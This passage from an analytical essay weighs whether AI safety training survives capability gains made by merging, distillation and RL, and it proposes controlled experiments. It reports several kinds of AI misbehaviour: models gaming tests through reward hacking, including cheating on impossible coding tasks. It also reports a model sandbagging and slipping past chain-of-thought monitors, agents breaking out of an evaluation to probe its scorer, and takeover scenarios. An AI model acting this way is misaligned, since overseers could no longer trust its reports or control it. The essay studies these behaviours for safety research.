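In the larger, 20-billion-parameter model, some of the cheating came back. The share of otherwise correct answers that the hint changed rose from 6.0 per cent after suppression by SFT to 11.5 per cent after the reasoning training. With suppression by RL, it rose from 6.3 to 12.7 per cent, or from about 7 questions to 14. The reasoning training did not make this model better at the questions without hints, so this loss, too, can't have come from a gain in ability, at least as measured by those questions. In a smaller Qwen model trained by SFT not to cheat, the rate hardly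 rose, from 3.6 to 4.2 per cent.

A third method did better in the larger model. He et al. started some of the RL attempts partway through an answer in which the model was already cheating, so that it learned to recover. With this method, the cheating rate was 1.7 per cent before the reasoning training and 3.8 per cent after it. How well the training lasted depended partly on how the model had learned the behaviour, as in Shang et al.'s work on transferring safety between models.

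### When the reward teaches bad behaviour

In RL, the reward can teach a model to behave badly, usually through reward hacking, in which the model gets the reward without doing what the developers wanted. Suppose a coding model solves a hard problem honestly in 1 per cent of attempts and tampers with the tests to make them pass in another 9 per cent. A grader that only checks whether the tests pass rewards both, so nine out of ten rewarded attempts are cheats, and RL reinforces each of them as strongly as an honest solution.

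Greater capability could make cheating more common, because a better programmer can find more ways to tamper with the tests, or less common, because a better programmer needs to cheat less often. Which effect is larger probably depends on how quickly the problems get harder and how good the grader is.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how a model that has exploited one weakness may learn a more general way of pursuing whatever the grader can be made to reward. The model may then start to take the grader into account and adapt its behaviour, including by pretending to be aligned. The survey says this happens in some cases, not that it is the normal result of RL.

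A bad reward can affect behaviour outside the training task. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes experiments that used RL to train the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded false information or insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In its written reasoning, the model occasionally took on a different identity, such as a "bad boy persona".

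Emergent misalignment was stronger in a version of o3-mini that had never learned to refuse harmful requests than in one that had. In this case, earlier safety training gave some protection against the effects of later training rather than simply being overwritten.

OpenAI looked for a cause in GPT-4o, which it had finetuned on wrong answers rather than trained with RL. After being finetuned to give bad advice about car maintenance, for example, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations that was most active when it processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Moving the activations in that direction made the original model misaligned, and moving them the other way made the finetuned models behave better. The researchers think finetuning strengthened a kind of character the model had already learned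 from its pretraining text.

The damage was also easy to reverse. A version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code stopped giving misaligned answers after training on 120 examples of secure code. Such damage may be harder to reverse when a model has learned to fool a grader over a long RL run, since the developers might not know what examples to train it on.

These experiments don't show that ordinary capability training causes broad misalignment. OpenAI rewarded wrong answers on purpose, and nothing suggests that the models became more capable. But the o3-mini result shows how RL could damage safety by rewarding bad behaviour, without overwriting the refusals, copying a donor or reasoning around a restriction.

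A composition experiment can't reproduce how a model learns to cheat during RL. Merging involves no reward, and plain distillation trains the recipient only to match the donor, so the recipient never discovers that cheating earns reward. It could still inherit cheating from a donor that learned it during RL. An experimenter could therefore study how reward hacking passes from one model to another, but not how often a capability gain would have produced it.

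The impossible coding tasks in OpenAI's midtraining experiment could be used to test whether distillation from an RL-trained donor transfers a tendency to cheat as well as skill. If it does, the recipient should cheat on these tasks more often after distillation than before. The refusal tests that most composition experiments use would probably not detect this change.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

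Composition experiments can also be judged by whether they predict what happens in real upgrades. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity ability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is a large capability gain by ordinary standards, though not necessarily the general kind Soares has in mind.

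OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra also became safer in most respects. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. It was better at staying within its permissions and less likely to take destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or deleting data. Its resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other outside content rose from 96.2 to 99.8 per cent.

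The main exception was how easily people could monitor Astra. Developers read a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks.

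These results can't show what the capability gain alone did to safety, because OpenAI changed the safety training at the same time. To improve alignment, it altered the pretraining data and the grading used in RL, and it also added new training against jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* mentions further training to refuse harmful cyber requests and respect safety restrictions. If greater capability alone had increased serious misbehaviour by half, and the new training had then cut it by two-thirds, Astra would still have received half as many flags as Sol.

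Astra's design may have changed as well. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that the model uses recurrent depth. This technique generally passes activations through the same layers several times, so a model can do more of its thinking without writing it down. OpenAI claims that this had little or nothing to do with the loss of monitorability, but the commentary expresses doubt. If the technique was responsible, the loss came from a design choice, and a different model of equal ability might have avoided it.

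OpenAI also introduced a new set of alignment tests for Astra, updated some of them less than three weeks after release, and dropped two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models did so well on them. It built one set of jailbreaks by instructing attacker models to defeat its earlier models. Those earlier models would do badly on these prompts even if Astra were no safer overall, so the comparison favours Astra. OpenAI reduced a different problem by taking half of the prompts in each test from an attacker it hadn't used in training, but these prompts also targeted the earlier models.

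Astra may also have recognised some of the tests. OpenAI had used Apollo's scheming tests in the midtraining experiment. Apollo, quoted in the AI publication Transformer, said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether it is aligned, because it was more often aware that it was being evaluated. If Astra did recognise tests, the capability gain itself could partly explain the improvement in at least some of the alignment scores, since recognising a test is a skill.

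### Would composition experiments have predicted this?

A simple reading of the composition experiments would have led to the wrong forecast. They mostly test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and adding ability often made refusals less reliable. But Astra refused attacks more reliably than Sol did. Monitorability got worse, and none of the merging and distillation experiments described earlier had measured it. By Willner's standard for antidepressants, the existing experiments would have failed on both refusals and monitorability.

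That judgment is too harsh on the refusal results. A merge without any safety data predicts what will happen if developers only add ability, and OpenAI did much more than that. A fairer test, which only OpenAI could run, would use a version of Astra from after the main capability training and before most of the safety training, if there was such a point. If refusals were weak at that stage, the composition experiments would have been right about the danger, and the finished model would show only that OpenAI had dealt with it.

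The failure on monitorability is more serious because choosing different tests probably wouldn't fix it. Researchers could fairly easily distill a strong reasoner into a recipient and check whether the recipient could now hide its intentions when told to. But if the recipient became harder to monitor, it might have learned to control its reasoning or might just have copied a less revealing style from the donor. And if the recipient kept its own architecture, the test wouldn't show the effect of architectural changes such as recurrent depth.

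Of the changes in Astra, the loss of monitorability is also closest to the worry behind the sharp left turn. Krakovna and colleagues' version of the threat includes people failing to notice a problem in time, and a model that controls its own written reasoning makes that more likely. OpenAI points out that most of its evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. So Astra is better able to hide bad behaviour, but OpenAI has not shown that the model does so unprompted.

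An earlier failure that year would have been even harder to predict. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Their interest in the scorer looks like the grader-directed behaviour in the survey on reward hacking, although the motive alone doesn't show that the agents learned it through RL.

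A merged chatbot that answers one harmful request at a time could not have revealed this, because the behaviour depended on long tasks, tools, a scorer to investigate and other agents to work with. A merged or distilled model placed in a similar environment might do the same if its donor had learned to pursue the scorer. But the experimenter would need to suspect that kind of behaviour in advance to build the right environment. OpenAI had the actual system and still didn't anticipate it, so forecasting it from a much weaker substitute would have taken a lot of luck.

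## What can be inferred from survival, and what from loss?

In a composition experiment, trained safety either survives or is lost. Either result is evidence about a real capability jump only if its likelihood depends on whether such jumps break safety training. So the experimenter has to ask what else could have caused the result, and whether the experiment could have triggered the feared failure at all.

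### A worked example

Let H be the hypothesis that trained safety fails at a real jump, and suppose a researcher starts out thinking that H is 50 per cent likely. All the probabilities here are illustrative. With even starting odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(H | result) = P(result | H) / (P(result | H) + P(result | not H))

Suppose the researcher merges a donor into a safety-trained model without any controls. Overwriting or a less safe donor could reduce refusals whether or not H is true, so loss is likely either way, say 80 per cent if H is true and 60 per cent if it is false. If H had a prior probability of 50 per cent, a loss raises it only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 57 per cent.

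Suppose the researcher controls for overwriting and donor effects, and counts only losses that neither explains. Such losses are less common than losses overall, and especially rare if H is false. If the probability of such a loss is 50 per cent when H is true and 10 per cent when H is false, observing one raises the probability of H from 50 to 83 per cent.

The controls don't help if the added capability is below the level at which the feared mechanism starts to work. Loss then has the same probability, say 10 per cent, whether or not H is true, so the probability of H stays at 50 per cent after either loss or survival.

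| Experiment | Chance of loss if H is true | Chance of loss if H is false | H after loss | H after survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Overwriting and donor effects controlled | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |
| Controlled, but below the level of the feared mechanism | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

The more surprising result changes the probability of H more. That result is survival when there are no controls (17 points, against 7 for loss) and loss when there are controls (33 points, against 14 for survival).

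Most of the merging and distillation experiments described earlier lacked these controls, so the safety losses they found are weak evidence for H. Repeating them wouldn't help much. If models lost safety in ten out of ten uncontrolled experiments and the results were independent, the probability of H would rise to 95 per cent, but overwriting could easily explain all ten losses.

Survival can also mislead if the merge fails to add the capability or if the experimenter protects the refusals, as AlignMerge does, because the refusals are then likely to survive whether or not H is true.

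### Why believers discount survival

Soares would put experiments on today's models in the bottom row of the table. In his analogy, chimps follow and learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to think a chimp with enhanced intelligence would be more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive and eat only to spread its genes. An animal's response to people before the enhancement doesn't show what it will want afterwards. He also thinks people have already seen most of the evidence that could have warned them.

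He and Eliezer Yudkowsky develop the point in an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A commenter reproduces the passage in the LessWrong discussion *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine testing a colleague called Bob as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of a country. Bob may behave well in the town because its people are watching and could still beat him up. An AI too weak to take over is in a similar position. Researchers could try to convince it that it had a real chance to take over, but they would need a theory of its mind to know whether the simulation put it in the same state as a real opportunity would. They couldn't test that theory in the real situation without risking a takeover.

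A merged chatbot that answers one request at a time has even less opportunity than Bob to gain something by abandoning its trained safety. If trained safety fails only when a system has such an opportunity, the chatbot will probably keep refusing harmful requests whether or not H is true.

Others in the discussion disagree. One commenter points out that two situations can differ and still be alike in the relevant respects, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Another, who works on alignment, expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable and more widely used than the last, and expects that if they were developing a tendency to pursue their own goals covertly, growing failures would appear well before any model could take over. Pope, as quoted in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, also thinks researchers can use experiments on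 current systems to assess the risks from the sources of rapid progress he considers, including AIs that learn by exploring.

The reply in the discussion is that developers could fix every failure they saw and still not know whether their methods would catch a model that could win, and they could lose by missing just one such model.

Much of this disagreement is about the level of capability at which failure would begin. Suppose that if H is true, failure is equally likely to begin at any of ten levels, and that if H is false, it never happens. Survival at the lowest two levels lowers the probability of H from 50 to 44 per cent, and survival at the lowest nine lowers it to 9 per cent. But if failure requires a model that could take over, then under H it would almost certainly begin at the top level, where nobody can test safely. Survival at the other nine would then barely lower the probability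 of H.

### Does this put the claim beyond evidence?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". They are criticizing the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They co-founded the AI company Mechanize and are answering its critics, so they have an interest in the outcome. They don't ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they compare the book's reasoning to suspecting that a colleague's homemade cookies are part of a plot to poison the office. They accept that such a plot is possible but say nobody should take the idea seriously without specific evidence.

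The comparison isn't quite fair, because people know from long experience that colleagues almost never poison anyone, while nobody has experience of AIs after a sharp capability jump. The objection also doesn't show that H is false. If both sides predict survival in small experiments, survival doesn't support the optimists either. Everyone keeps the probability they started with, and a believer in H has to defend theirs with theory alone.

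But someone who gives no weight to survival can't cite a loss as support for H. If survival is equally likely whether or not H is true, so is loss, because the two probabilities add up to one. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares cite six kinds of bad behaviour in current models, including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, as things their theory predicts. Yet they treat friendly behaviour as poor evidence of a model's motives, because its developers trained it to seem friendly.

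A researcher can consistently treat loss as much more informative than survival, but survival still has to count for something. Suppose the researcher thinks that, if H is true, there is a 10 per cent chance that the feared mechanism already works at the level of a controlled experiment. Suppose also that the chance of loss is 50 per cent if the mechanism works at that level and 10 per cent otherwise. The probability of loss is then 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 per cent if H is true, compared with 10 per cent if H is false. If the researcher initially gives H a probability of 50 per cent, a loss raises it to 58 per cent and survival lowers it to 49 per cent.

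*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that good behaviour should count for much more. It accepts that current models may be too weak to take over, but says they are also too weak to hide scheming in their written reasoning, where nobody has found them planning a takeover. If that is right, researchers don't need to give a model a real opportunity to betray them, because its reasoning should reveal its intentions first.

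GPT-6 Astra weakens that argument because the model has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor. The post's claims about good behaviour are also open to dispute. One commenter cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35 per cent of impossible coding tasks, even when the prompt told it to report the problem instead.

At least one worried participant in the discussion of the book said their expectations would shift if models had near-zero failure rates on safety tests of tasks within their abilities, or if researchers completely understood how GPT-2 Small, a tiny, old language model, works. Even near-zero failure rates probably wouldn't change their overall view. Another commenter warned against trying to drive failures to zero, because any fall in the rate would then look like progress.

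The objection that the claim is unfalsifiable is therefore fair against anyone who won't say where the mechanism should begin or what it should do. A proponent could answer it by naming, in advance, a capability and a trained behaviour that should fail once a model acquires that capability. If the behaviour survived in a model with the capability, that would be evidence against the claim.

### What survival still shows

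If refusals survive, a gain of this kind and size doesn't always break them, whatever one's view of H. This rules out the claim that every large gain in reasoning destroys refusals, though Soares doesn't make that claim. A developer planning a similar upgrade also learns that at least one way of adding the ability preserves refusals.

The conclusion applies only to the behaviour tested, and its precision depends on the number of tests. If a merged model complies with none of 400 harmful requests, the number Ma and colleagues used, its true compliance rate on such requests could still be as high as 0.7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or about 7,000 in every million.

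Loss likewise shows only that adding capability in this way can break this behaviour. That is a good reason to retest a model's safety after every merge or distillation, even if the loss came from overwriting and provides almost no evidence about the sharp left turn.

### One model, four routes

None of the studies described earlier brought the same safety-trained model to the same level of ability separately by merging, off-policy distillation, on-policy distillation and RL. An experiment that did so could separate the effects of gaining the ability from the effects of the method used.

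To make the donor, it is better to start by giving the same base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. One result is the recipient, and the other is its twin, which becomes the donor after RL on mathematics and coding. If the donor were instead an RL-trained copy of the recipient, adding the full difference between the two to the recipient would reproduce the donor, so the merge would be identical to an RL-trained model.

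For the merge, the experimenter subtracts the original twin's weights from the donor's and adds the difference to the recipient's. Subtracting the base model's weights instead would add a second dose of safety training, which could make the refusals look more durable than they are. Other copies of the recipient learn from the donor through two kinds of distillation, and a final copy gets RL on the same problems without a donor.

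After its RL, the donor should still refuse as often as the recipient. To test for copying, the experimenter should also make a second donor with similar ability but no safety training, and repeat the merge and the distillations with it.

RL is probably the hardest route to steer to an exact score, so the score it reaches can be the target for the other routes. The score should cover several subjects, and the donor's ability limits how high the target can be.

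The experimenter should test several mixing weights in the merge and several checkpoints in each training run, then plot refusals against ability for every route.

### Separating the gain from the change

To control for overwriting, the experimenter should change the weights of another copy of the recipient by as much as those of the more capable models changed, without making it more capable. One way is to train it to write its solutions in a different style.

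Matching the size of the weight change isn't enough, because equally large changes can have different effects. In Shenfeld and colleagues' small network, three measures of that size explained only 34 to 58 per cent of the variation in forgetting, far less than KL divergence did. In the two-weight model, changes of (−2, 0) and (0, −2) to a recipient at (1, 0) are equally large, but only the first stops the model refusing.

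A second control should therefore match the KL divergence instead. Shenfeld and colleagues measured lost abilities rather than lost safety, so using both controls is sensible.

The number format used to store weights can also distort the comparison. RL had seemed to change only a small share of a model's weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to a low-precision format that rounded small changes away. With 32-bit numbers, the trained models performed identically, but the changes were no longer sparse. All the models should therefore train at the same high precision.

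### New domains and repairs

Soares predicts that ability will spread to new domains but alignment won't, so the tests have to include domains that neither the safety training nor the capability training covered. The experimenter could leave some kinds of harmful request out of the safety training and some subjects out of the capability training, then test the model on the omitted requests and subjects before and after the capability gain.

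In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, a user proposed an answer, which was always right, and the model confirmed it. The model got better at finding greatest common divisors and at a related operation that wasn't in the examples. It also began to confirm users' wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly, including questions about capital cities and medicine.

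Examples of correcting users' mistakes mainly stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on similar subjects. Azarbal and colleagues needed examples about common divisors to stop it on that subject. A safety test on the same subject as the safety examples would therefore have made the model look safer than it was. They chose data that was obviously likely to make the model agree with wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary capability training has that effect.

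The researchers compared seven ways of adding a skill while preserving alignment, in this experiment and in one where they trained a larger model on bad medical advice, and found a consistent trade-off between the skill and alignment. In the medical experiment, mixing in about 300 examples of good behaviour slightly reduced general alignment, while penalising KL divergence from the original model's answers to the same examples worked much better. The four-route experiment should therefore add no safety data while the model gains the capability, or add it only in a separate version, because the result could depend heavily on how the experimenter used that data.

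If a model loses safety, the experimenter should measure how few examples restore it. They could train copies of the damaged model on 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 examples of appropriate refusals until one regains the original refusal rate. They should do the same with a model from the same base that never had safety training. If the damaged model needs far fewer examples, much of its earlier safety training probably survived.

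Yong and Bach mixed their 50 safety examples into the reasoning training, whereas earlier work by Wang and colleagues used 1,000 after it. Neither number measures the fewest examples needed to repair lost refusals.

The repaired model also needs tests in new domains. In a toy experiment, Azarbal and colleagues taught a model a rule that assigned colours to points depending on a trigger word. They then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions, and the model forgot the original rule for every other category of words. Adding examples with one word from another category restored the rule for that word, but usually not for other words in the same category. Similarly, a few safety examples might restore refusals only for requests much like those examples.

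### What each pattern would mean

| Result of the four-route experiment | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All four routes lose safety and the controls keep it | The ability itself, or something needed to learn it, undermines safety |
| All four routes and the controls lose about as much safety | Changing the model overwrites its safety training |
| Merging and off-policy distillation lose safety, while on-policy distillation and RL keep it | The loss is a side effect of those two methods, so they exaggerate the danger from RL |
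| Only RL loses safety | The reward or the model's own exploration causes the loss, so composition experiments miss it |
| Only recipients of the donor without safety training lose safety | The recipients copy the donor |
| Safety holds for familiar kinds of request but falls in new domains where ability rose | Ability generalises further than safety training |
| All four routes keep safety at every strength and in new domains | A gain of this kind and size need not break the tested behaviour |

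Loss on all four routes but not in the controls would be the controlled loss in the worked example, which raised the probability of H to 83 per cent. The evidence for H would be stronger if refusals held at low ability and began to fall at about the same ability score on every route, even though the routes changed the weights by different amounts. Overwriting would be the more likely explanation if refusals fell steadily as the mixing weight rose, including at settings too weak to add any skill.

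A failure confined to new domains would look most like Soares's prediction, provided the model had refused requests in those domains before the gain. If it had never refused them, the failure would only show a gap in the original safety training. The experimenter should also compare domains where ability rose with domains where it didn't. If refusals fell equally in both, general damage to the safety training would be a more likely cause than better reasoning.

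If safety were lost only under RL, the worked example would no longer apply to composition experiments. Safety could survive every merge because merging left out the cause of the failure, so its survival would be no reason to lower H, however large the gain in ability. Researchers would then have to study the RL run itself, varying the reward and the amount of exploration separately to find out which caused the loss.
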